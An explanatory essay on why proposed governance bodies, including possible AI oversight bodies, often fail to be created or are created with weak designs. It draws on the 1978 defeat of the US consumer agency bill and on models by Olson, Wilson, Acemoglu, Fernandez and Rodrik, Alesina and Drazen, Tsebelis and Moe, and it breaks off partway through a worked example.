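# The political bargains behind new governance bodies, and why good designs often fail to be adopted

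## Why creating a governance body takes a bargain

A governance body is a lasting organisation with a legal mandate to set rules, inspect, license or coordinate in some field. Examples include drug regulators, aviation boards and environmental agencies, and some people now want similar bodies for advanced AI. Creating one requires a law or a treaty, and so the consent of people who may expect to be worse off as a result. Political scientists and economists study how supporters win that consent, what they give up for it, and why they often fail.

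In the 1970s American consumer groups asked Congress for a federal agency that would argue the consumer's side when other agencies made decisions. A White House memo, Kendall (1975), *S. 200, The Senate Consumer Protection Act of 1975*, described a body that could appear before agencies and courts but, by its sponsors' account, could not force any business to change its practices. The Harvard Crimson's *Consumers Rain Nickels on Congress* covered the "nickel campaign" of 1977, in which supporters argued that the $15 million office would cost each American about five cents. Green (1978), who had campaigned for the bill, wrote in *Why the House Voted Down The Consumer Bill* that one chamber or the other had passed it five times in seven years. President Carter and the Speaker of the House backed it, and Harris polls found the public in favour by 55 per cent to 28. On 8 February 1978 the House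 rejected it by 227 votes to 189 (Voteview, *Key Vote 95th Congress > House > Vote 747*).

Poll results on public support for the office varied with who ran the poll. *Little Support* (1975), an editorial in the Montclair Times, a New Jersey newspaper, cited an Opinion Research poll of more than 2,000 people in which 75 per cent opposed the office. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce circulated a survey with 81 per cent opposed, but its key question described an additional agency "on top of all the other agencies", and Green reports that the Library of Congress judged the survey biased. The Harris figures seem more reliable, though they also come through Green.

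Opponents had reasonable objections. Congressman Rahall (1978) said existing agencies ought to do this work already and taxpayers should not fund another bureaucracy to do it. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, objected to a "super agency" with the power to intervene in any regulatory procedure. An advocate that takes part in every proceeding can delay any of them, even if it has no power to give orders.

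The two sides explained the result differently. In a message reprinted by Common Dreams (2023), the National Association of Manufacturers told its members that business deserved all the credit, because it had drawn attention to the growth of bureaucracy and made the House realise that "red tape was not justified". By that account, the lobbying worked by persuading the House. The consumer campaigner Ralph Nader blamed money. Nader's *Post Mortem on the Consumer Agency's Defeat* describes members of the House who accepted the bill's merits but said they could not risk alienating business donors. Both accounts are a little convenient, since a trade association needs to show its members that their dues are well spent, and a defeated campaigner would rather blame money than a failure to persuade. Green also points to public hostility to government and the vote's delay from November to February.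 He reports, but rejects, the view of a few members that Nader's own pressure had put them off.

### The terms of a deal

An interest group is a set of people or firms organised to influence policy, such as an industry, a union or a campaign group. The term also covers government departments defending their own powers. The status quo is the arrangement that continues if nobody agrees on a new body. In 1978 it meant that consumer questions stayed with the agencies that already handled them. Supporters of a new body have to win at every stage, while opponents only have to prevent agreement. In a 1975 essay, summarised on a University of Vermont course page, the political scientist James Q. Wilson argued that the separation of powers makes it especially hard to create an agency in the United States. He also argued that once a programme benefits a particular interest, it is exceptionally difficult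 for a majority to alter. Because the founding terms are so hard to change later, everyone has a reason to fight over them at the start.

In a political bargain, groups able to block a new body accept it in return for something, often a change in its design. A side payment is money, an exemption, a seat or a concession on another matter that one side gives to win the other's consent. The consumer bill's sponsors tried to bargain by offering a compromise version, which Green writes had gained 14 new votes by November 1977. In the final vote, they still needed twenty more members to switch sides. The true gap may have been narrower, since business lobbyists had expected a margin of eight that morning and several members voted no only once the bill was clearly lost.

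If the sponsors had won the missing votes by giving up the right to go to court, or by exempting the industries that complained loudest, the office might have been created but achieved very little. A proposed body can fail in two distinct ways: it may never be created, or it may be created in a form that cannot do its job, sometimes because of the concessions that got it created.

A governance body is "well-designed" here if it has the powers, money, information and independence it needs to achieve the purpose stated when it was created. This is a narrower test than whether the body is good for the public, and some bodies that pass it mainly serve an industry.

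### Ten firms and ten million people

The people who would lose from a worthwhile governance body are often able to block it. The standard explanation comes from *The Logic of Collective Action*, by the economist Olson (1965). Olson argued that rational, self-interested people in a large group will not act to achieve a common goal, even when every one of them wants it, contrary to what most writers on politics had assumed.

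A rule that would cost ten firms $10 million each and benefit ten million people by $20 each has $200 million in benefits and $100 million in costs, so on a simple count it should pass. But each of the ten million people has little reason to give even $5 to a campaign for it. She gets her $20 if the rule passes, whether or not she gave, so she comes out ahead only if her gift raises the chance of passage by more than 25 percentage points. In a crowd that size, it raises the chance by almost nothing. A firm facing a $10 million loss can spend $1 million on lobbyists and come out ahead if they cut the rule's chances by more than 10 percentage points, even if the other nine firms contribute nothing.

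Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member gains enough to pay the whole cost alone. In an "intermediate" group no member would do that, but there are few enough members that each notices whether the others are paying, and the outcome could go either way. The ten million are a "latent" group: nobody notices a missing contribution, so nobody reacts to one. Size hurts them again through the cost of organising, because someone has to find the members, strike an agreement among them and staff an office before the first letter goes out. (Small groups have troubles of their own. Olson expected them to stop short of the effort that would suit them best, with the largest members carrying the smaller ones.)

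A pledge that binds nobody unless everybody signs would not solve this problem. Olson considered a version in a footnote. If every signature is necessary, each signer can hold out for a bribe, and because they can all see this, the deal fails.

In theory, the ten million could also buy the firms off. If each gave $11, the fund would hold $110 million, enough to pay every firm $11 million for its $10 million loss, and each contributor would still be $9 better off. The political Coase theorem is the idea that people would always strike such deals if bargaining had no costs. But collecting $11 from ten million people is the same problem as collecting $5. *The Coase Theorem, Applied to Markets and Government* (Holcombe 2018) restates Olson's argument in terms of bargaining costs, which are low enough for small groups to bargain over policy but high enough to shut most of the public out.

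A new body's sponsors control the text of the bill. Exemptions, a smaller budget or a seat on the board are natural concessions to offer in exchange for support, because sponsors don't have to collect money from the public to provide them. So even before looking at any cases, there is reason to expect sponsors to win support by compromising the body's design.

### Large groups that organise anyway

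Olson's theory that large groups stay idle seems to conflict with the strong lobbies that unions, farmers and doctors had when he wrote. He replied that these lobbies are by-products of organisations people join for a "selective incentive", which is either a benefit only members get or a penalty only non-members face. The organisations then spend part of the proceeds on politics. Unions could make membership a condition of a job. The American Medical Association had its journals and some quiet professional coercion. Olson contrasted it with the professors' association, which had no comparable power because scholars got their journals and conferences from separate learned societies.

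The reply works well for doctors but less well for the environmental movement. Melnick (1998), in *Strange Bedfellows Make Normal Politics*, grants that some environmental groups attracted members with calendars and group discounts, and that large foundations funded others at the start. But he thinks that in the long run they have depended on what Wilson called purposive incentives, meaning that people send small sums because they believe in the cause. If a defender of Olson counts belief as a selective incentive, the theory can explain any group and so predicts little. Melnick concludes that Olson's model was not so much wrong as "seriously incomplete", which seems about right.

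The consumer vote poses the opposite problem for Olson. He thought business lobbies were strong when each represented a single industry. He classed business as a whole as a latent group like any other, and noted that some observers regarded the manufacturers' support for a measure as the "kiss of death". Yet in 1978 the broad associations defeated a bill that touched nearly every industry. The by-product argument can account for this. Local chambers of commerce attract members by offering business contacts, and about 5 per cent of the manufacturers' association's members supplied about half its money. These organisations had met their running costs long before anyone proposed a consumer office. The prospects of a new body depend a great deal on which side already has an organisation when the bill is introduced.

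Business groups usually make up most of the organised lobbies. Olson cites an index of lobbies from the late 1940s in which 825 of 1,247 organisations represented business. A Princeton teaching text, *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, puts corporations, trade associations and professional associations at about 52 per cent of nearly 14,000 interests in a 2006 directory. These figures don't show how often lobbies win, which is much harder to measure.

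### Wilson's four kinds of politics

Olson's conflict between a small group and a large one is only one possibility. In the closing chapter of *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), a collection of studies of nine regulatory programmes, Wilson sorted policies by whether their benefits and costs each fall on a few or are spread across many.

| Benefits | Costs | Wilson's name | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
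| Concentrated | Spread | Client politics | Civil Aeronautics Board |
| Spread | Concentrated | Entrepreneurial politics | Environmental Protection Agency |
| Concentrated | Concentrated | Interest group politics | Occupational Safety and Health Administration |
| Spread | Spread | Majoritarian politics | Social Security Administration |

Congress created the Civil Aeronautics Board in 1938 and gave it control over fares and over which airlines could fly between states. *Assessing the Lay of the Land* describes the board as the government manager of a cartel. It kept new airlines out and opposed fare cuts until the 1970s, while passengers had no organisation to object on their behalf. Judged by its stated purpose, however, the board was not badly designed, because Congress had wanted a strong domestic airline industry and got one by the late 1940s.

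Workplace safety set unions against employers, and both could hire lobbyists, so the fight was more even. In 1935, arguably no well-organised group fought for or against Social Security, a pension scheme that covered and taxed nearly everyone. The Depression and very large Democratic majorities were enough to get it passed.

Clean air is the hard case, and the one that most resembles a body for the general public. Everyone gets slightly cleaner air, and a limited number of companies pay for it. Wilson named this kind of politics after the person who makes such a law possible, a political entrepreneur who speaks for people who have not organised. Melnick, drawing on the political scientist R. Douglas Arnold, explains that Nader did this by labelling votes in Congress as for or against the consumer. He never organised consumers, which is nearly impossible, but legislators had to worry that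 a challenger would use the label at the next election. Environmental groups copied the method with a list of the worst legislators, the "Dirty Dozen".

The consumer office belongs in the same row of the table and had the same entrepreneur behind it, but it was defeated. Wilson's categories describe what kind of fight to expect, not who will win. *Assessing the Lay of the Land* says that a proposal usually fails when only its opponents are organised, and recommends changing which groups are involved. Advocates of freer trade, for instance, recruited exporters who stood to gain, which set one group of organised firms against another.

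That manoeuvre exposes a difficulty in the scheme. The Princeton text drops Wilson's distinction between concentrated and spread costs, on the ground that politics decides where the costs fall, and sorts by who has an organisation instead. It also files environmental protection under interest group politics, since environmentalists now have organisations too. Peter Schuck objects that often nobody knows beforehand who will benefit or bear the costs, a point that appears in a review of Wilson's book by DeLong (1982), in *Models of Regulation*. Both objections are fair, and both help to explain why bargains are possible. If everyone knew who would bear the costs and nobody could change it, there would be less to negotiate. Because drafters can move the costs, a sponsor can shift a burden away from whoever is best placed to block the bill.

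### Kinds of evidence

Some of what researchers know about these bargains comes from formal models, in which they state their assumptions about what each player wants and derive what the players will do. The $20 example is a very small model of this kind. Researchers can use a model to prove that a worthwhile body could fail for a given reason, but they need historical evidence to tell whether a particular body did. Melnick doubts that any simple model could predict or explain a law as complicated as the 1990 Clean Air Act.

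In a laboratory experiment, a researcher can change one condition and hold the others constant. But the setting is less realistic, because volunteers playing for small sums have less at stake than trade associations protecting a market. Surveys reach actual voters, but a few words in the question can change the answers a lot, as the Chamber of Commerce's poll on the consumer agency suggests.

Case histories are the best source on who gave what to whom, but they have selection problems. Wilson admitted that he had picked his agencies by "no particular plan", and DeLong found the chapters too unsystematic to convince readers not already inclined to agree. Proposed bodies that were never created also tend to leave thinner records than bodies with archives and press offices, and the people who write about a defeat, like Green and Nader, have often recently been on the losing side.

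Statistical studies cover many more cases but usually cannot show why two things are correlated. In 1971 the economist George Stigler published an influential theory that regulation generally benefits the industry it regulates. Coglianese thinks the theory deserves its influence but concedes that Stigler's data did not rule out competing explanations, including the public-interest theory Stigler meant to challenge.

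Attempts to set up oversight bodies for AI are hard to assess because they are still under way. Observers can follow the offers and threats as the parties make them, but public statements made during a negotiation are also attempts to influence it, and a body that looks strong in a draft may look weaker in the final law.

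## Models of why beneficial reforms are blocked

Suppose somebody manages to collect $11 from each of the ten million people, enough to buy off the ten firms. Economists and political scientists have built models in which the deal still fails, even though everybody in them is rational and knows what they want.

The benchmark for these models is the political Coase theorem. The ordinary Coase theorem holds that if property rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing, people will agree on the arrangement that produces the most, regardless of who owned what at the start. *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (Acemoglu 2002) sets out the political version. If bargaining cost nothing and promises were binding, the winners from any worthwhile change would compensate the losers, and a society would end up with the policies and institutions that suited it best, regardless of who held power. It would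 follow that any proposed governance body that failed to be adopted was not worth creating.

By Acemoglu's account, the economist Gary Becker thought that competition between pressure groups pushes governments towards efficient policies, and Donald Wittman argued that democracies with rational voters generally adopt them. A wasteful policy leaves possible gains unclaimed, and lobbyists are good at spotting such gains. Anyone who thinks that a worthwhile body was not adopted therefore has to explain what prevented the payment that would have secured its adoption. Acemoglu complains that much earlier work assumed that powerful groups enrich themselves wastefully, without explaining why they don't do it efficiently and keep the difference.

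### Promises that nobody can enforce

A commitment problem exists when a deal fails because one side cannot bind itself to keep its promise once it has what it wanted. Courts can enforce a contract between two companies because the state backs the courts, but nobody is strong enough to enforce a deal against the state itself. Acemoglu finds that both rulers and citizens face this problem. Rulers who stay in power cannot bind themselves not to use it later, and if they step down in return for an income, they can no longer force the citizens to keep paying.

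Suppose the ten firms accept a new regulator because its sponsors promise to keep the fees low. Once the regulator exists, the next legislature can raise the fees, and the firms have given up their best chance to stop it. If the public instead pays the firms first, they can take the money and keep lobbying to weaken the regulator.

Acemoglu's model has a ruler and a large number of identical citizens. In each period, the citizens first decide how much to invest and whether to use a method of production that the ruler can tax or a less productive one that he cannot. Then the ruler sets the tax. The output has already been produced, so a ruler who thinks only about the current period takes all of it. The citizens foresee this and choose the method he cannot tax, so his only income is from natural resources.

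Both sides would prefer a deal in which the ruler steps down in exchange for a regular payment slightly above that resource income. The citizens, now safe, would invest fully and have plenty left over after the payment. Acemoglu shows that if either side could make a binding promise, investment would reach its efficient level, and the balance of power would affect only how they divided the proceeds.

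Repetition can partly replace a binding contract. If the citizens hide for good after one betrayal, the ruler has to weigh a single large grab against a stream of moderate taxes. A ruler who is sure of staying in office will keep a deal that supports full investment if

1 − β ≤ α(1 − b)

β is the weight that both sides put on the next period compared with this one, so a perfectly patient person has a β of 1. The right-hand side is the extra income per period from working in the open and investing fully instead of hiding. α depends on how productive investment is, and b on how good the hidden method is. The left-hand side is the value of the grab, spread out as an equal amount per period, with the output from full investment counted as 1. If the ruler loses office with probability q at the end of each period, however well he behaves, β(1 − q) replaces β.

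If cooperation adds 0.2 per period and β is 0.9, the left-hand side for a secure ruler is 1 − 0.9, or 0.1. This is less than 0.2, so he keeps his word. If he has a one-in-five chance of losing office each period, the left-hand side rises to 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.28, and he breaks it. The gains from the deal are the same, but he is less likely to be in office to receive them.

Turnover can help sustain the deal if rulers lose office for breaking a promise, rather than regardless of what they do. In another version of the model, the citizens can try to remove a ruler who has cheated, and the deal is easier to sustain when they are more likely to succeed. When full investment cannot be achieved, giving the citizens more bargaining power lowers investment further, because they bear the cost of investing while the ruler collects part of the return.

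This is a reason for someone designing a bargain to prefer concessions that take effect at once, or that only a new law can undo, over assurances about how the new body will behave. An exemption in the founding statute is worth more to a suspicious industry than a reassuring speech from the sponsor. It is also riskier to grant, because the sponsor cannot easily withdraw it if it cripples the body.

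### Losing power as well as income

*Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that the groups most likely to block beneficial change are "political losers", who have power now and expect the change to take it from them. The more common explanation, that groups block change to protect their incomes, has two problems. Groups that lose only income often fail to block anything. The Luddites, for example, were skilled weavers whom machines had put out of work, and they did not stop mechanisation. And a group strong enough to block a profitable change would usually do better to allow it and tax the proceeds. Political losers can't rely on this, because once they lose power they can no longer tax anything or hold anyone to a promise of compensation.

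Their model has a monopolist who also controls the political system and can pay to keep out a rival with better technology. As a made-up example, suppose that power is worth $10 million to the monopolist, its profits are $4 million, it could raise $6 million by taxing the rival, and blocking costs $1 million. If it is certain to keep power either way, it gets $13 million by blocking and $16 million by letting the rival in, so it lets the rival in even though its own business disappears. Now suppose that it has a 90 per cent chance of keeping power if it blocks and a 50 per cent chance if it doesn't. If it blocks, it keeps its profits even if it loses power, but it can tax the rival only if it keeps power. Blocking is then worth $12 million on average and letting the rival in is worth $8 million, so it blocks.

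In general the monopolist blocks when

(k − s)T + P > sR + C

where k and s are its chances of keeping power with and without blocking, T is the value of power, P is its present profit, R is the tax it could raise from the rival and C is the cost of blocking. If blocking does nothing for its hold on power, k equals s and the first term vanishes. What remains is an ordinary business calculation, which a productive enough rival can always win as long as the monopolist has some chance of staying in power.

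Acemoglu and Robinson apply this to the landed aristocracies of nineteenth-century Europe, which stood to lose income from industrialisation almost everywhere because growing cities would push wages up and rents down. In Britain and Germany the landowners let it happen. The House of Lords protected British landowners into the twentieth century, and the Prussian Junkers allied with industrialists and won tariffs on grain. The rulers of Russia and Austria-Hungary feared that railways would spread revolution. In 1850 Russia had 501 kilometres of track and the Habsburg empire 1,357, against 5,856 in Germany and 9,797 in Britain. Russia changed its policy only after defeat in the Crimean War showed the tsars how dangerous it was to be backward.

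The history fits the model, but Acemoglu and Robinson call their explanation speculative, and four countries that differed in so many other ways cannot show whether it is right. Their later model, in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (2002), predicts more precisely that elites block change when political competition is limited and their power is at risk, but are unlikely to do so when competition is strong or when they are so entrenched that nothing threatens them.

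With a new governance body, the political losers may well be inside the government. A department whose inspectors would move to a new agency loses no profits, so there is no obvious sum to offer it as compensation. The model implies that it will want a guarantee of continued influence, such as a seat on the board or a veto over certain decisions. Sponsors can easily offer that, but the new body will then have to share its authority with a department that opposed its creation.

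### Not knowing who will win

In the models so far, people know how the reform would affect them. In *Resistance to Reform*, Fernandez and Rodrik (1991) showed that a majority can vote down a reform that would make a majority better off, simply because some of the people who would gain don't know beforehand that they would.

Rodrik later gave a version of the argument with 100 voters. A reform would give 51 of them 5 each and cost the other 49 of them 1 each, for a total gain of 206. If all voters knew whether they would win or lose, the reform would pass by 51 votes to 49. But only 49 of the winners know that they will win. The other 51 voters know that two of them will gain 5 and 49 will lose 1, but not which. Each of them therefore expects (2 × 5 − 49 × 1)/51 = −39/51, or about −0.76. They all vote no, and the reform fails by 51 to 49. This happens even though the voters calculate correctly,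 are not especially averse to risk, and know that a majority of the 100 would be glad of the reform afterwards.

The original paper uses different figures but the same logic. In its example, 60 per cent of people work in a sector that the reform would hurt. A third of them would adapt and gain 0.2 each, while the rest would lose 0.2 each. Everyone in the other sector would gain 0.2. Society would gain 0.04 per head, but each person in the threatened sector expects to lose 0.067, so 60 per cent vote against it.

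Compensation looks easy in the 100-voter example. The uncertain voters expect to lose 39 in total, so the 49 sure winners could each pay about 0.80 to win the support of all of them and still keep 4.20. Under majority rule, the sure winners need only two more votes, which would cost them about 0.03 each.

Compensating the losers should work if the money is paid when the reform passes. If it is only promised for later, the winners can cancel it. By then, the 51 winners know who they are and can keep the reform in place without the losers' votes. The uncertain voters can foresee this before the reform passes. Fernandez and Rodrik give this as the reason "bribing" schemes may fail, though they add that one would have to study particular schemes to be sure.

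Uncertainty can also lead voters to accept a reform that most of them will lose from. In a second example from the paper, 90 per cent of people work in the threatened sector, and each of them has a small chance of gaining 0.3 and a large chance of losing 0.067. The expected result is a gain of 0.015, so they vote yes, but 70 per cent of the population turns out to lose. The losers repeal the reform at the next vote, which is a loss overall because this reform also raised total income. Fernandez and Rodrik argue that there is a bias towards the status quo because voters who try a reform find out how it affects them and can reverse it, while voters who reject one learn nothing and go on rejecting it. People who expect a repeal may refuse to support even a reform they like, because they would have to adapt to it fully for only a short benefit.

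In Taiwan and South Korea in the early 1960s, Chile in the 1970s and Turkey in the 1980s, authoritarian governments opened up trade against the wishes of business, which then became the policy's firmest defender. Fernandez and Rodrik wanted to explain this reversal, and their model can do so without assuming that anyone changed their mind about economics.

In a 2004 comment, also titled *Resistance to Reform*, Ciccone showed that in Fernandez and Rodrik's full trade model, where workers can move from the threatened sector to the favoured one at a cost, uncertainty can also produce a lasting reform that fully informed voters would have rejected. Workers who don't know their cost of moving are attracted to the reform by the chance that it is low, and they can stay put if it turns out to be high. After the reform passes, prices shift in favour of the favoured sector and some workers move there.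 They then vote to keep the reform, including some who would have been better off if it had never passed. Uncertainty therefore creates no general bias against reform in this model, although Fernandez and Rodrik had used it to demonstrate one.

Ciccone also built a modified version of the model in which workers have no sunk moving costs. The bias returns in that version, but uncertainty also blocks some harmful reforms. An earlier draft, *Resistance to Reform* (Ciccone 2001), makes the point with a simpler example in which all voters are equally uncertain and uncertainty blocks only policies that would lower total income.

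In the example of the 100 voters, if no one knew who would win, each would expect to gain 2.06 and the reform would pass unanimously. It fails because 49 people know they will win, which leaves the others with worse odds. If the figures were reversed, so that 51 people gained 1 and 49 lost 5, fully informed voters would pass the reform by 51 to 49, although it would destroy 194 in total. Voters who knew nothing about their own prospects would each expect to lose 1.94 and would reject it.

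Fernandez and Rodrik proved that uncertainty can block a good reform, but not that it usually does. A sponsor should find out which groups are unsure whether they would gain. In the 100-voter example, the reform would pass if just two of the 51 uncertain voters learned that they would gain, so a careful study of who gains could do as much as compensation and be politically easier. A trial period would not help, because the uncertain voters expect to lose during the trial and then be outvoted when it ends.

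All this assumes that voters calculate expected values. In *Rodrik and Economic Policy Reform*, published on Bet On It, the economist Bryan Caplan criticises Rodrik for refusing on principle to consider that voters might be economic illiterates who systematically underestimate the benefits of reform. If Caplan is right, sponsors need to persuade voters rather than pay them. His view and the model both fit a public that resists a reform and later accepts it, so the trade histories don't show which is right. Experimenters have tried to get better evidence by giving volunteers known odds and letting them vote.

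### Waiting for the other side to give in

Some reforms stall even though everyone agrees that they are necessary. In *Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?*, Alesina and Drazen (1991) consider governments that let unsustainable deficits run on for years when every party knows that taxes must rise or spending must fall. They argue that this happens because the parties disagree about who should bear the burden, and each hopes that the other will give in. They model the delay as a war of attrition, which biologists devised to describe two animals fighting over a prize. Both animals lose more the longer the fight lasts, and it ends when one drops out.

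Each group knows how much the delay costs it, but can only guess at the cost to its rival. The group that gives in takes on the larger share of the burden. At every moment, then, a group compares the cost of holding out a little longer with the likely benefit, and it concedes when

cost of waiting a little longer = chance that the rival gives in during that time × gain if it does

Two industries might both accept the need for a safety regulator, but each want the other to pay the levy that funds it. If winning is worth $50 million more than conceding, and delay costs each industry $1 million a month, an industry will hold out as long as it thinks its rival has more than a 2 per cent chance of giving in during the next month. If the levy is more even, so that winning is worth only $10 million more, the threshold rises to 10 per cent and the industry concedes sooner. If the levy is perfectly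 even, neither industry gains by waiting. Alesina and Drazen derive the general result that a more uneven expected burden leads to a longer expected delay.

A few other predictions follow. If people find ways to live with the problem, as they do with inflation, the delay grows because waiting hurts less. If the poor suffer most during the delay, they also bear the largest share of the cost because they are least able to hold out. Partial fixes could shorten or lengthen the delay.

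Alesina and Drazen's fullest example is France after the First World War. In the autumn of 1922 the finance minister proposed raising income tax by 20 per cent across the board. The Conservatives, who wanted higher indirect taxes, and the Socialists, who wanted a levy on capital, blocked the proposal. Eighteen months of inaction followed, while inflation rose and money left the country. Raymond Poincaré finally succeeded in 1926 with a programme that closely resembled one he had proposed in 1924. It raised indirect taxes and cut rates for the richest taxpayers, so the right had won. Israel's stabilisation of July 1985 likewise contained many measures that the government had previously rejected. In Britain, where the Conservatives dominated politics after the First World War, the deficit ended much sooner than in France.

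These cases are well chosen, and Alesina and Drazen concede that no single model can explain every delay. *Who Adjusts and When?* (Alesina, Ardagna and Trebbi, 2006) provides some broader support. In a large sample of countries, stabilisations were more likely during crises, under new or strong governments, and where the executive faced fewer constraints. The link with crises is less impressive than it sounds, because governments have little reason to reform policies that seem to be working, and if a country in crisis does nothing, one can always say that the crisis was not yet bad enough.

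The model also treats the division of the burden as fixed, although in real negotiations the parties bargain over that division. If supporters of a new body are deadlocked over how to share the burden, a sponsor should be able to end the deadlock sooner by proposing a more even split, or by making delay harder on both sides. Defeated proposals are worth keeping, since the same terms may be acceptable two years later.

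### One veto too many

The finding that stabilisation is easier under an unconstrained executive fits the political scientist George Tsebelis's theory of veto players. A veto player is a person, group or chamber that can stop any change to the status quo by withholding consent. Tsebelis's central point is that adding a veto player never enlarges the set of changes that can pass, and often shrinks it.

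Suppose possible regulators are rated for strength from 0 to 10, and the present patchwork of rules rates 2. Each veto player has a preferred strength and accepts any proposal at least as close to it as the present rules are.

| Veto player added | Favourite strength | Would accept | Acceptable to everyone so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| President | 8 | 2 to 10 | 2 to 10 |
| Lower chamber | 5 | 2 to 8 | 2 to 8 |
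| Upper chamber | 3 | 2 to 4 | 2 to 4 |
| Finance ministry | 1 | 0 to 2 | 2 only |

With three players, a weak regulator is still possible. Adding a fourth player, who wants less regulation than already exists, prevents any change from passing.

The number of veto players alone is a poor guide to whether a reform will be blocked. Removing the lower chamber from this example would change nothing, because its preferred policy lies between those of the president and the upper chamber, so it would accept any proposal that they both accept. Tsebelis called this absorption. A sponsor who spends a year winning over the lower chamber wastes that time if the finance ministry is the obstacle.

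The table leaves out side payments. Moving from 2 to 3 would bring the president and both chambers one step closer to what they want and take the finance ministry one step further away. If a step is worth the same to each of them, the three who gain could compensate the one who loses and still be better off, perhaps through an unrelated matter such as next year's budget. The political Coase theorem predicts that they will. The commitment problem is one reason they might not, because if the budget comes a year after the vote on the regulator, the ministry has to trust them to keep their promise.

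Veto players can also make a deal easier to trust, because one that needed four signatures to make will probably need four to undo. Tsebelis also expected agencies to have more freedom where there are many veto players, because politicians who dislike an agency's decision must all agree before they can overrule it. In Acemoglu's model, too, checks on rulers make efficient bargains easier to sustain. These arguments suggest a trade-off for anyone trying to create a governance body, since the more people who can block it, the more credible promises about its future become, but the harder those promises are to obtain.

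### Was the blocked reform worth having?

Most of these models assume that a reform would do more good than harm, then explain why it fails. A sceptic can question that assumption, since the reform may have failed because it had real drawbacks that its supporters left out. A regulator can delay useful products and make mistakes, and firms have to hire people to deal with it. Opponents of the consumer agency said much the same, and no model of blocked reforms can show that they were wrong.

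Acemoglu considers how defenders of the political Coase theorem could explain policies that look bad. In 1999, opening a medium-sized business cost more than 200 times as much in the Dominican Republic as in the United States, relative to average income. A defender could reply that the two countries differ, and that lowering the cost may not be worth the investment under Dominican conditions. Acemoglu also cites the economist Harold Demsetz, who argued that before the fur trade, it cost North American Indians more to enforce private rights in land than those rights were worth. An institution may therefore be missing because its benefits would not justify its cost. People can also disagree in good faith about what a policy will do, in which case nobody is blocking a reform they know to be good.

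Measuring how institutions affect prosperity requires places that started out alike and acquired different institutions for unrelated reasons. Acemoglu uses Korea. In 1950 the North and the South shared a language and culture and had about the same income per head, roughly $770. Half a century later, income per head was $1,183 in the North and $12,152 in the South. Honest disagreement might explain why the two sides chose different systems in the 1940s, but it can hardly explain why the North's leaders kept theirs through the 1990s, when its failure was obvious. Acemoglu draws a similar lesson from European colonies. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), in its background paper for that year's economics prize, credited Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and Robinson with significant progress on the difficult task of measuring how political institutions affect prosperity.

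The gap between North and South Korea is good evidence that countries can keep very bad institutions for a long time, and so against the political Coase theorem as a general rule. It is much weaker evidence about whether a particular agency deserved to exist, because the gap is far larger than any effect a consumer office could have had. Foreign powers also played a large part in setting up both systems, so the case does not show a domestic bargain breaking down.

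A sponsor also cannot settle the question by pointing to reforms that became popular later. In Ciccone's model, workers defend a reform once they have rearranged their lives around it, even if they would have been better off without it, and firms that grew up under a new regulator may do the same. The compensation that opponents would have accepted would be better evidence. If the winners could not have afforded a large enough payment, the costs were probably real, but if the opponents would have taken the payment and did not believe it would come, the obstacle was the lack of a credible commitment to pay. Asking opponents is unreliable, however, because a firm that hopes for compensation has an incentive to exaggerate its losses.

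## Models of why agencies are created with weak designs

Opponents who don't trust a promised payment can instead ask for a say in how the new agency will work and have the terms written into its founding statute.

The political scientist Terry Moe built a theory around this kind of exchange in two essays, published in 1989 and 1990. It concerns structural choices, which are decisions about an agency's form, such as its location, leadership, procedures or funding, rather than its policy. The 1989 essay says that "American public bureaucracy is not designed to be effective," as quoted in Wikisum's *Moe*, a set of graduate students' notes.

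In Moe's account, interest groups do most of the designing. Legislators rarely put much effort into controlling an agency as a whole and mostly want to be able to intervene on particular matters. Presidents care how well the government performs because voters and historians judge them on it, but they also want agencies they can direct, so they add their own controls.

Moe gives two reasons why political winners design weak agencies. They usually have to compromise with opponents, who use their influence over the design to weaken the agency. They also face political uncertainty, the risk that they will lose power and their opponents will inherit the agency, so they restrict it themselves. A group that won outright and expected to govern forever would instead hire suitable professionals and give them considerable freedom, because the professionals would know more than the group.

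### Ways to weaken an agency

Suppose the chemical industry can block a bill for a chemical-safety agency, but will let it pass in return for changes to the agency's design. It could ask for split authority, so that one body writes the rules, another inspects factories and a third hears appeals. Each can then hold up the others and blame them for the delay. Moe thinks business won this sort of "ingeniously fragmented" arrangement for OSHA, the American workplace safety agency.

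A multi-member board is slower than a single director because a majority has to agree. If the law reserves half the seats for each party, the board can deadlock. Supporters of an agency sometimes want a board too, because staggered terms can protect it from a hostile new government. If five members serve five-year terms and one seat comes up each year, that government needs three years to appoint a majority. *Designing Agencies* (Gersen 2011), a review of this research, cites Craig Volden's finding that American states use insulated boards more when their legislators face greater political uncertainty.

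Slow procedures might require the agency to announce its plans, take comments, hold hearings and publish an analysis of the consequences before it could restrict a chemical, which would stay on sale in the meantime. Gersen notes that very short deadlines can also do damage, because a rushed agency is more likely to make a bad decision that a court or legislature will overturn. If any company can sue and judges can strike down a rule over a gap in the evidence, the agency also has to prepare every rule as if it will end up in court.

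An expiry date changes what happens if nobody acts. To get rid of a permanent agency, opponents have to pass a law, but to get rid of an expiring one they only have to block its renewal. An agency with a 90 per cent chance of surviving each renewal has a 59 per cent chance of surviving five. Expiry dates also have respectable defenders. McNollgast, in *The Political Economy of Law*, describe a school of legal scholars who like them because they make political oversight rare and visible, in place of quiet daily interference. (McNollgast is the joint pen name of Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast.)

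Funding an agency through an annual grant, rather than a levy it collects itself, gives opponents a similar opening every year. They can underfund the agency without arguing against its purpose. Congress can also use a short clause in a spending bill to forbid an agency from spending any money on enforcing a particular rule.

The industry might also ask for the agency to be placed in a department hostile to its mission. A chemical-safety office inside a ministry that promotes manufacturing, for example, would depend on people who consider it a nuisance for its budget and senior staff.

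Supporters and opponents of a new agency can both want detailed rules and court review. Supporters want protection against a later hostile government, while opponents want grounds for the industry to sue now. The two sides differ more over politicians' access to the agency. Supporters want few political appointees and little formal oversight, while opponents want "structures that allow politicians to get at the agency". An agency built to satisfy both may have rigid rules and still be open to interference. Hiring professionals such as doctors and engineers is probably the protection that least hampers the agency, because they tend to resist political pressure and are also useful to its work.

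### Why supporters tie their own agency's hands

An illustrative example, with invented numbers, shows when supporters would choose a weaker agency without any pressure from opponents. A flexible agency is worth +10 to its makers while they govern and −10 when their opponents do, because the opponents can turn the same powers against them. A constrained agency is worth +4 and −1. If p is the chance that the makers lose power, the average values are

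flexible: 10(1 − p) − 10p = 10 − 20p

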